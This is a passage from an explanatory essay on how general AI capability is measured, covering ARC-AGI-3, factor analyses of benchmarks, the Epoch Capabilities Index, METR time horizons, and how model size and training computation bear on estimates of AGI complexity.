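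GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels when it ran on the adapted setup. ARC Prize had expected that machines would still need many more actions than people after learning to finish the games. It found instead that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

Counting actions measures experience with the new game but leaves out practice on other games. Frieder used reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, to adjust the parameters of some entries based on records of earlier runs. None of that practice was on the test games, but it would still count as experience or prior knowledge in Chollet's formula. The rise from 0.51% to 70.3% on the standard setup therefore combines better learning with better preparation, and the score doesn't show how much each contributed.

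### Where the system ends

A language model retains nothing between requests. The software around it, which engineers call a harness, has to resend any earlier information the model needs. In ARC-AGI-3 each move requires a new request, so the harness determines what information the model has about the game so far.

In the standard setup, the model can carry forward notes it chooses to keep. OpenAI examined an early form of this setup in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result. The software showed the model its past moves and short notes but discarded the private reasoning behind them after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at every turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest part.

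OpenAI's engineers then changed two settings. One kept the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarised a long record instead of cutting off its beginning. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced only a sixth as much text. ARC Prize replied that a uniform setup without special settings for any company keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. It has since decided to report both kinds of result. The gap is large for several companies' models:

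| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The standard and adapted scores both measure a model together with software, because the standard setup is also software that decides what the model gets to see. The choice between them should depend on which makes the fairer comparison with people. The human players remembered their own reasoning from one move to the next, as models do on the adapted setup. On the standard setup, a model loses its reasoning between moves and has only the notes it wrote. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to succeed even then, because it would know what to write down. That is a reasonable requirement for a machine, but the human players, who had no notepad, did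 not have to meet it.

Other harnesses do much more than preserve a model's memory. Zeng and colleagues built one that makes the model write the rules of a game as a program, test the program against everything seen so far, and use it to plan the next moves. This harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13% to 95%. The model's parameters did not change, but the researchers had supplied a method for investigating unknown games. In Chollet's terms, this method is prior knowledge that came from people. OpenAI's two settings contain no advice about games, so it is more reasonable to count them as part of the learner's own memory.

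The distinction is less clear when a model creates such tools itself. ARC Prize also tried GPT-6 Astra with software that let it run its own code. For the maze with guards, the model wrote programs to find routes, handle combat, predict the patrols, and check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, because the human players had no way to run code. But the model needed only the ability to run programs and wrote the game-specific ones during the test, so by Chollet's measure those programs are acquired skill.

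The choice of setup can decide whether a system passes, but it hardly changes the system's size. In OpenAI's July experiment, the preserved record held up to 175,000 tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. If the model has a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, each takes fewer than 18 bits, so a full record takes about 3 million bits, less than a two-thousandth of the size of even Karpathy's small chatbot. The two settings also add little to the design if the software that carries them out is already there. We can therefore estimate a system's complexity without deciding exactly where the system ends, as long as we include any large database or other model that it consults.

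### What a perfect score leaves open

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". It also warns that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI. This could mean that the test covers only part of the definition, or that the definition is incomplete.

There is good evidence that the test covers only part of the definition. The definition includes "any skill", while the games are small, always respond to an action in the same way, and have fixed goals. Learning to comfort a grieving friend or run a restaurant is very different. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, was impressed that the model builds explicit descriptions of how a game works, but expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. ARC Prize gave its warning before any model had done well on the test, so it can't have invented the warning to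 explain away an unwelcome result. It had said the same about ARC-AGI-1 when o3 did well in 2024.

The plans for the next test are harder to reconcile with the definition. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, will concern an "invention gap" and require genuinely new ideas. ARC Prize is also considering how to test whether AI can improve itself. Most people never produce an idea that is new to the world, and no human has redesigned their own brain. A machine could learn every ordinary human skill as fast as a person does and still fail such a test. If failing it would count against a claim of AGI, the working definition requires more than the published one.

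The partial test explains most of ARC Prize's caution, but the definition is also incomplete. "Any skill a human can" acquire doesn't specify which skills to sample or how many would be enough, so nobody can know when a set of tests covers it. When one benchmark becomes too easy, a new one fills in a little more of what the phrase means. This is a sensible way to direct research, but it is much less useful for deciding how large an AGI must be, because the standard can change each time a machine meets it.

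According to ARC Prize, a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is not sufficient for AGI, so the size of GPT-6.2 Astra gives no upper bound on the complexity of an AGI. If the average person scores 48%, a perfect score is not necessary for human-level intelligence either, so even the size of the smallest program with a perfect score would give no lower bound on the complexity of that intelligence. However, the size of any system that scores at least 48% is an upper bound on how complex a machine must be to learn *these games* about as well as a typical person.

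## Measuring general capability by statistics, without a definition

ARC Prize started with a definition of intelligence and built tests to match it. Other researchers collect many models' scores on many tests, look for a pattern and turn it into a scale, without first deciding what the scale measures. The best precedent is temperature, which people also measured before they could explain it.

### Thermometers before temperature

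The philosopher Hasok Chang tells this history in his book *Inventing Temperature* (2004). People began with touch, which is enough to tell boiling water from snow. The first instruments had no numbers and showed only whether something was getting warmer or colder. People trusted them because they mostly agreed with touch, and later used them to correct it. For example, a deep cellar feels warm in winter and cool in summer, but the reading on a thermometer there hardly changes.

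Numbers required fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling points of water. Even with the same fixed points, thermometers disagreed in between. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, gives Chang's comparison of three liquids:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Testing whether a liquid expands evenly with temperature requires a thermometer that is already correct. Researchers could still rule out water, because it shrinks as it warms from 0 to about 4 °C, so a water thermometer falls in that range while every other sign shows warming. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault compared the remaining candidates by checking only whether thermometers of the same kind gave the same readings. Mercury thermometers made from different sorts of glass gave different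 readings at high temperatures, while the readings of air thermometers matched well. He therefore preferred air, without relying on a theory of heat. When William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, worked out a theoretical definition of temperature around 1850, air thermometers matched it closely.

In *How scientists made temperature measurable*, Granados Mateo asks what people had to stabilise before "how hot" could become a number. Researchers can already rank AI systems roughly, much as people can rank temperatures by touch. Everyone agrees, for example, that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than GPT-2. Researchers can use this rough ranking to reject some tests. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues rejected theirs when people scored about the same as Q-learning. Researchers can also check whether different tests agree, as Regnault did with thermometers.

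The analogy with temperature is weaker in other respects. The boiling point of water is easy to reproduce, but intelligence has no natural fixed point, and people differ too much to serve as one. Developers also train models on tasks that resemble the tests, a problem that doesn't arise in measuring temperature. Temperature is a single quantity, because two objects that are each in thermal equilibrium with a third are in equilibrium with each other. One number is therefore enough to predict which way heat will flow, but two models with the same score on one test can have very different scores on another.

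*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) adds that AI has no unit like the Celsius degree, which always represents the same difference. A higher score is usually evidence of a better model, but a rise from 40% to 50% on a test may represent a much larger or smaller improvement than a rise from 50% to 60%. Scores can therefore rank models without showing how far apart they are.

### The general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed the general factor, the oldest way to turn many scores into one scale. It later became the top level of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory.

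The table shows invented scores for four models on three tests. In parentheses are the scores predicted from a single number per model, g.

| Model | g | Maths | Coding | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.5 | 20 (20) | 30 (29) | 50 (47) |
| B | −0.5 | 40 (40) | 40 (43) | 60 (59) |
| C | 0.5 | 60 (60) | 60 (57) | 60 (71) |
| D | 1.5 | 80 (80) | 70 (71) | 90 (83) |

The predictions come from three formulas: 50 + 20g for maths, 50 + 14g for coding and 65 + 12g for reading. They account for all the variation between models in maths, 98% in coding and 80% in reading, or 93% on average. Model C's reading score is lower than its g predicts, but a single number still captures most of the information in the three scores. Factor analysis is a way to find the g values and formulas that capture this information best, without anyone having to define g.

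Ilić and Gignac looked for such a factor in language models in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). Other researchers have repeated the analysis with newer models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used ten well-known benchmarks, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) used five.

| Study | Models | Tests | Variance the main factor explains |
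|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |

In people, the general factor typically explains 40% to 50% of the variance. The figures for language models are higher, but the models range from tiny ones that can barely follow a question to the largest, and such a wide range makes scores rise and fall together. The higher figures therefore don't mean that machines have more general minds. The three studies also used different statistical methods, and nineteen models is a small sample for this kind of analysis.

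Researchers don't always find one dominant factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews an earlier analysis of 29 models by Ryan Burnell and his colleagues, who found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The largest, comprehension, explained only 33% of the variance the tests shared.

A factor is general only across the tests that researchers choose to include. Ilić and Gignac did not call their factor artificial general intelligence, noting that their tests covered a narrower range than a full IQ test and that a truly general intelligence should also do well on spatial tasks.

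### Why the scores rise together

Larger models tend to do better on most tests, which could produce a general factor even if the skills tested were otherwise unrelated. Among schoolchildren of different ages, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age. Similarly, if two skills each correlate at 0.8 with model size and have no other connection, they will correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

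In the study of 29 models, comprehension had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Ilić and Gignac also found that larger models had higher general scores. A statistician can remove the effect of size and see what remains. For two tests that each correlate 0.7 with size and 0.7 with one another, the remaining correlation is

(0.7 − 0.7 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.21 / 0.51 ≈ 0.41.

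In that case, size would explain only part of the pattern. Size and general ability may also be compatible explanations, since larger networks might score better on everything because they have more of some general ability.

Shared training data is harder to correct for. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of text, and a developer who gathers more and better text raises the model's scores in history, coding and arithmetic all at once. Many open models are also modified copies of a few originals, so 591 models provide far fewer than 591 independent observations. A better experiment would train models of the same size on different material and test whether their scores in different subjects still rose together.

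Even a general factor that fits the test scores perfectly could have many causes. Soon after Spearman, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that one appears if the mind consists of many small, unrelated abilities and each test draws on a random selection of them. If there are 1,000 equally important abilities and each test uses 600, two tests will share about 360, and their scores will correlate at about 360/600 = 0.6, even though each ability contributes only a tiny part of that correlation.

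The difference between these explanations matters for estimating complexity, because a single general mechanism might have a short description, while a thousand unrelated skills would probably need a long one. Both can produce the same table of scores, so a general factor gives no upper or lower bound on the length of the program that produced them.

### One scale for models and benchmarks

A plain average of scores is unfair to models that took harder tests, and most models have taken only some of the available ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI introduced in 2025, deals with both problems by estimating the ability of the models and the difficulty of the benchmarks together. Its basic equation is

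predicted score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α(C − D)</sup>),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope (α) of 0.1, a model with a capability of 130 should score 12%, one at 160 should score 73%, and one at 174 should score 92%. A program adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes until the predictions fit the known scores as well as possible. Two models that have never taken the same test can still be placed on the same scale if other models' scores link their tests.

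The fit doesn't determine the scale's zero or unit. Its predictions stay the same if ten points are added to every capability and every difficulty, or if every distance is doubled and every α is halved. Epoch AI therefore needed two fixed points, as thermometer makers did, and set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. On 11 November 2026 it gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 169. Six days later it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Fable 5.2. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, but the 24-point rise from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2 took only fifteen months.

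The index assumes that one number per model is enough, so it builds in a general factor instead of testing for one. Its units also have no meaning outside the index. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that this is the tradeoff for combining many benchmarks in one measure. The equation doesn't determine whether a typical person would score 120 or 220, or which score would count as intelligence.

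In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Lexin Zhou and colleagues rated what a task demands rather than inferring its difficulty from how many models fail it. They wrote 18 scales for demands such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of particular subjects, and had a language model rate thousands of test questions on each. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds about half the time.

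Suppose a question needs level 4 reasoning and level 1 knowledge of chemistry. A model with level 5 reasoning and level 2 chemistry will probably answer it, while a model with those levels reversed probably won't, although both have the same average. Zhou and colleagues tested 15 language models and found that the ratings predicted success on individual questions better than methods trained directly on the questions' text. The advantage was greatest for unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks, where predictions are most useful.

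Unlike a score on the Epoch index, a rating of 4 on these scales has a written description that stays the same when stronger models appear. However, people had to decide which 18 demands to include. Good predictions are evidence that they chose well for existing tests, but they still had to list the properties that matter. Using this list to identify an intelligent machine would also require setting a minimum level for each property.

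### Measuring tasks in human time

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. METR pays professionals who average about five years of experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is (1 × 2 × 4)<sup>1/3</sup> = 2 hours.

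Each model attempts every task about six times. METR then fits a curve that relates p, the model's chance of success, to t, the human time:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log<sub>2</sub>(t).

Here α reflects how able the model is, and β how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the time at which p is one half, which makes the left side zero and gives t = 2<sup>α/β</sup>. For a model with a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6, the curve predicts 65% success on one-hour tasks and 35% on four-hour tasks. At 80% reliability, the same model's horizon is 24 minutes. If the curve still held at 99% reliability, the horizon would be about 36 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

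A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people; models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than length clearly makes tasks hard for a model.

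Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 models on 228 tasks to examine how well the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI. Human time predicts difficulty well over the whole collection, but between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside software, the link between human time and difficulty can be weak, as METR itself found for tasks that involve understanding videos.

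Measurements are least reliable for the longest tasks. METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January. Of the 228, 31 took people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of these, and the other times were estimates. In a March research note, METR (2026) suggested that correcting for errors in human times might reduce the horizons of leading models by around 30%, but could not rule out anything between 0% and 60%. By May, METR was warning that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable.

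METR then added longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best figure in March 2025 had been about one hour. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

The growth rate of the time horizon is more trustworthy than its level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a blogger who writes as ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's results, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person's time and another's would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, so 27 hours would become 62 or 12. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. At one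 doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 is about four months of progress.

Whether progress looks explosive depends on the scale. The best time horizon doubles every few months, while the best Epoch index score rises in a fairly straight line. Nguyen and Fithian noticed something similar in METR's data. Their model gives each AI an ability score with no reference to hours. Once rescaled, these scores match METR's original estimates almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved time horizons do. METR's chart may therefore track general ability at these tasks better than it tracks human time.

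### A trend needs an end point

A trend in time horizons can give a date for any task length somebody names. If the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, the number of months until models reach a horizon of H hours is

3.6 × log<sub>2</sub>(H / 27).

Starting from 20 November 2026, this gives:

| End point | Human working time | Doublings needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month's work | 167 hours | 2.6 | September 2027 |
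| One year's work | 2,000 hours | 6.2 | October 2028 |
| A 40-year career | 80,000 hours | 11.5 | May 2030 |

The trend has no bend or landmark where intelligence begins, so we can't use it to decide which row describes an artificial intelligence. The dates in the rows differ by almost three years. The original 2025 forecast avoided this problem by using a chosen end point, software tasks that take people a month. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) chose a "Superhuman AI Researcher" as the end point. They define it roughly as the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers and fire all the human ones than have the best human team in the world without AI. They expect it in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

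Short extrapolations have done reasonably well. In January 2026 the best measured model had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra guessed 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. In November METR reported 27 hours, which is close to her guess, although METR had changed the tasks since she made it. In March she had worried that she had been much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 was estimated at 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval for that estimate was 5.3 to 66 hours.

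Long extrapolations are riskier, partly because difficulty may not keep rising with human time in the same way. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why it should beyond the roughly 30 hours covered by the tasks they studied. A task that takes a person a year might be hardly any harder for a model than one that takes a month, or it might be vastly harder. Researchers can't settle the question for 40-year tasks by measurement, because they can't time people on enough of them.

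The kind of task also matters. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or 18 months at METR's rate, and closing the gap would take longer if Naam is right that OpenAI's internal horizon is growing more slowly. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models in METR's update had weaker results on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

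A forecaster who sets the end point at "one month of work" still has to specify the kind of work and the reliability. Even then, the horizon formula gives a date but not the size of the system, because it doesn't include the number of parameters or lines of code.

### What the numbers leave out

People who can prove theorems can almost always count coffee mugs, and a general score for machines has construct validity only if a similar inference works for them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with easy questions. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

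The questions come in families of four close variants, and 18 models answered them repeatedly. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and across the variants in a family, the same five averaged 85.8%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

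Part of the drop is simple arithmetic. A person or model that answers each question correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four in a row right only 0.97<sup>4</sup> = 88.5% of the time. The questions were also a biased sample of easy ones. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts, and if the failure seemed absurd. We therefore can't infer from the results how often models fail at simple tasks in general.

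They do show that a leading model can miss questions far below its apparent level, which can't be seen from a single score. The Epoch index's equation predicts that a very capable model will almost never fail an easy test, and METR's curve predicts near-certain success on tasks that take a person seconds. Both predictions can hold on average and still be wrong about pictures of mugs, especially if few of the tests used to build the scale include pictures. For the same reason, Ilić and Gignac were right to be careful about a factor drawn mostly from text.

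In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) conclude that evaluators should stop trying to measure intelligence. They found that models with higher scores on the ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles were not reliably preferred in LMArena, where users compare answers side by side. Users may reward style or friendliness, so this is weak evidence that the puzzles fail to measure intelligence, but it is a good reason not to choose a chatbot by its puzzle scores. They argue that evaluators need to measure only generality, which they define as a model's average performance over a distribution of tasks. They see no need for a fixed list of tasks or for a hidden quality called intelligence that explains the results.

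This works well for choosing a product, because a company knows roughly which tasks it has. When there is no particular user, somebody has to choose the distribution of tasks, as Majumdar points out. Choosing "the tasks that need intelligence" would require a definition of intelligence.

Dhar and colleagues propose a second measure, generality. They plot a system's success rate against task difficulty, calculate how widely its successes are spread, and define generality as one divided by that spread. The aim is to reward systems that succeed at everything up to some level over systems with scattered successes. By their formula, if a system solves every task up to difficulty a and nothing harder, its squared spread is a<sup>3</sup>/12. A system that reaches difficulty 2 therefore has a generality of 1.22, while a stronger one that reaches difficulty 10 has a generality of 0.11. The measure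 makes sense only for comparing systems of similar ability. A very short program that solves all the easiest tasks and no others would count as highly general, so requiring generality puts almost no lower bound on complexity unless somebody also specifies how hard the tasks must be.

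## What the systems already built show about complexity

A working machine gives an upper bound on the complexity needed for anything it can do, without a definition of intelligence or a scale for measuring it. If a language model can translate Finnish, then translating Finnish takes no more storage than the model has. Anyone who considers the model intelligent can also take its size as an upper bound on the size an intelligent machine needs.

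Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the sizes of their leading models, so this reasoning can't put a number on the best systems of late 2026. Sizes are public for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* that Kimi K3, among the largest of these, has 2.8 trillion parameters.

### Four figures for one model

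The Chinese company DeepSeek released its model V4-Pro on 24 April 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, puts the model level with the leading closed models of the time on many reasoning tests. According to Trilogy AI's *The Gap Closes Again*, V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens.

V4-Pro takes up 3.2 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Its training text takes up about 130 terabytes, forty times as much, at about four bytes per token. Even if perfect compression reduced the text to one bit per character, it would still take up about 16 terabytes. V4-Pro therefore can't contain all of its training text.

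Developers estimate training computation with a simple rule, which *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also uses: six FLOP per token for every parameter that takes part in processing the token. V4-Pro divides most of its network into "experts" and sends each token to only a few of them, so just 49 billion parameters are active at a time. The estimate is

6 × (49 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (33 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

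The length of the code is harder to find, because DeepSeek published V4-Pro's parameters and a paper but not the program used to train it. The basic design is probably not very long, since developers reuse it. For example, Raschka's *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* describes the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 as a scaled-up version of DeepSeek's earlier V3.

### Two hundred lines of Python

In February 2026, Karpathy published *microgpt*, a far shorter program than nanochat. It is a single file of 200 lines that trains a small language model and generates text with it, using only Python and no library like PyTorch. In his guide to the program, also titled *microgpt*, Karpathy says he "cannot simplify this any further". The file has roughly 9,000 characters, including comments, or about 72,000 bits.

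The program learns to invent names. It reads a name one letter at a time, gives each possible next letter a probability, and computes an error that is larger when it gave the actual next letter a lower probability. It then works out how a small change to each of its 4,192 parameters would affect that error, and adjusts them to reduce it. After training on 1,000 names, which takes about a minute on a laptop, it produces names such as "kamon" and "vialan".

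| | microgpt | nanochat, $100 version | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 9 kilobytes | 334 kilobytes, plus libraries | Unpublished |
| Parameters | 34 kilobytes | 1.1 gigabytes | 3.2 terabytes |
| Training text | 7 kilobytes | 24 gigabytes | About 130 terabytes |
| Training computation | 2 × 10<sup>8</sup> FLOP | 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |

As with nanochat, changing a few numbers in the *microgpt* source code makes its network far larger. With 48 layers instead of 1 and a width of 1,600 instead of 16, it would have about 1.5 billion parameters, nearly as many as GPT-2.

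But microgpt is far too slow to train a large model. At the speed it reaches on Karpathy's laptop, V4-Pro's training computation would take about 100 billion years. Most of what a production system adds is meant to reduce that time. It processes millions of tokens per step on thousands of graphics processors, stores numbers less precisely to save time and memory, and splits text into chunks instead of single letters. Developers then train the network further on sample conversations and on its own scored answers, which turns a program that continues documents into an assistant. Karpathy says that none of these additions changes the core algorithm.

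That describes the mathematics fairly, but the additions still count towards the length of any runnable program. If the additions and the libraries came to ten million lines of forty characters each, the code would take up 400 megabytes. That is over 40,000 times the size of microgpt but only an eight-thousandth of the size of V4-Pro's parameters.

### Turing, Kurzweil and Smith again

Several earlier estimates now have a counterpart among real systems, provided that both measure the same kind of complexity.

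| Estimate | Figure | Kind of complexity | Present counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | 125 megabytes (10<sup>9</sup> bits) | Storage of a finished machine that plays the imitation game | Llama 3.1: 810 gigabytes |
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 50 megabytes | Initial design: the useful DNA | nanochat's code: 0.33 megabytes, plus libraries |
| Smith, 2006, before dividing | 290 kilobytes or 4 megabytes | Initial design: a cell's chemical network | The same |
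| Smith, 2006, after dividing | 6 or 81 kilobytes | The difference between an ape's design and a human's | None |
| Cotra, 2020, smallest anchor | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Computation while a person grows up | V4-Pro's training: 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |

The comparison with Turing is the fairest. Jones and Bergen also tested Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model with 405 billion parameters, and interrogators took it for the human in 56% of games when it was given a persona. At 16 bits per parameter, the model takes up 6.5 trillion bits, 6,500 times Turing's figure. This doesn't show that Turing guessed too low, because Llama 3.1 also stores program code, several languages and more facts than any interrogator could ask about in five minutes. A much smaller model might play the game equally well.

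Kurzweil's figure and the length of nanochat's code both measure an initial design, but the DNA needs a living cell to read it, and the code needs Python and PyTorch to run. If ten million lines of supporting software were counted, the code would be longer than Kurzweil's useful DNA, not far shorter. The designs also produce different results, since nanochat's cheapest model talks like a kindergartener. So the two quantities are of the same kind, but comparing them can't show whether Kurzweil was right.

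It is a coincidence that Smith's 6 kilobytes are close to microgpt's 9. Smith's figure covers only what would turn an ape into a human, while microgpt's is the size of a complete program, which can only make up names.

V4-Pro's 3.2 terabytes of parameters are better compared with the brain's synapses, which are estimated to hold at least 10<sup>14</sup> bits, about four times V4-Pro's size. Comparing them with Kurzweil's 50 megabytes would be a worse mistake, because his figure is for the brain's initial design and V4-Pro is a trained system. That comparison would make the machine seem 64,000 times as complex as a brain.

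### The same score with fewer parameters

These sizes are already out of date as upper bounds for many tasks. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured how quickly the number of parameters needed for a given score falls. They trained six small reference models, with 5 million to 828 million parameters, and fitted a curve for how prediction error falls as such models grow. They used larger models to relate that error to test scores, which let them estimate how many parameters a reference model would need for any score. They then defined

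capability density = parameters a reference model would need for the same score / parameters the model has.

A model's density compares its size with that of a reference model that scores equally well, so a model with 4 billion parameters that matches a reference model with 12 billion has a density of 3. Sun Maosong's team calculated the density of 29 open models from their scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Meta's first Llama, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, and the best models of 2024 reached about 3. The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. The final version of the study covers 51 models up to April 2025 and puts the doubling time at 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, a model needs about an eleventh as many parameters to reach the same score a year later.

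The rate depends on the tests, and Xiao and colleagues warn that some developers train on material resembling the test questions, which inflates the measured density. They attribute much of the improvement to more and better training text. The first Llama was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Developers have therefore partly exchanged one kind of complexity for another, using more text and computation in training to make the finished system smaller.

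The trend also can't continue for long. If V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters halved every 3.5 months, a single parameter would be enough in less than twelve years. There must be a minimum, but the trend doesn't show where it is.

The number of parameters needed to store facts may already be close to its minimum. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested factual knowledge in 100 open-weight models. If the densing law applied to facts, models of the same size would have gained about 15 percentage points a year. The measured gain was under two points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and is smaller than V4-Pro, beat the previous best open model at mathematics and programming when it could reason at length, but was far behind V4-Pro on knowledge.

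A requirement to know facts is also one of the few that give a real lower bound on complexity. Suppose a machine must know the birthdays of ten million people without looking them up. Each birthday takes about 8.5 bits, so by the same counting argument as for coin tosses, almost no list of ten million random birthdays fits into much less than 85 million bits. But nobody considers a person unintelligent for not knowing them. A definition of intelligence that requires a lot of stored knowledge gives a higher minimum than one that lets the machine use a library.

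### The same ability with less computation

The computation needed to train a model to a given level is falling too, though researchers disagree about how fast.

| Estimate | Evidence | Yearly reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Over 200 results on predicting text, 2012 to 2023 | About 3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Scores on 38 benchmarks, combined | About 6-fold |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | Review of the published estimates | About 10-fold |
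| MIRI | Models that reached each level with the least computation | About 60-fold |

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, found that the requirement halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This is the tripling in efficiency that Cotra's forecast missed. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to give each model a capability score C, and related it to its training computation F:

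C = k log F + b.

Here k is the gain from using more computation with the same methods, and b reflects the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k, from three families of Llama models, is 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Training a model to the same capability therefore took e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup> ≈ 6 times less computation each year. But k differed so much between the three families that the yearly reduction could have been anywhere from none to 50-fold.

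Anson Ho, who led both studies, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess is that the requirement falls tenfold per year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate in the table. At that rate, the requirement would halve every two months.

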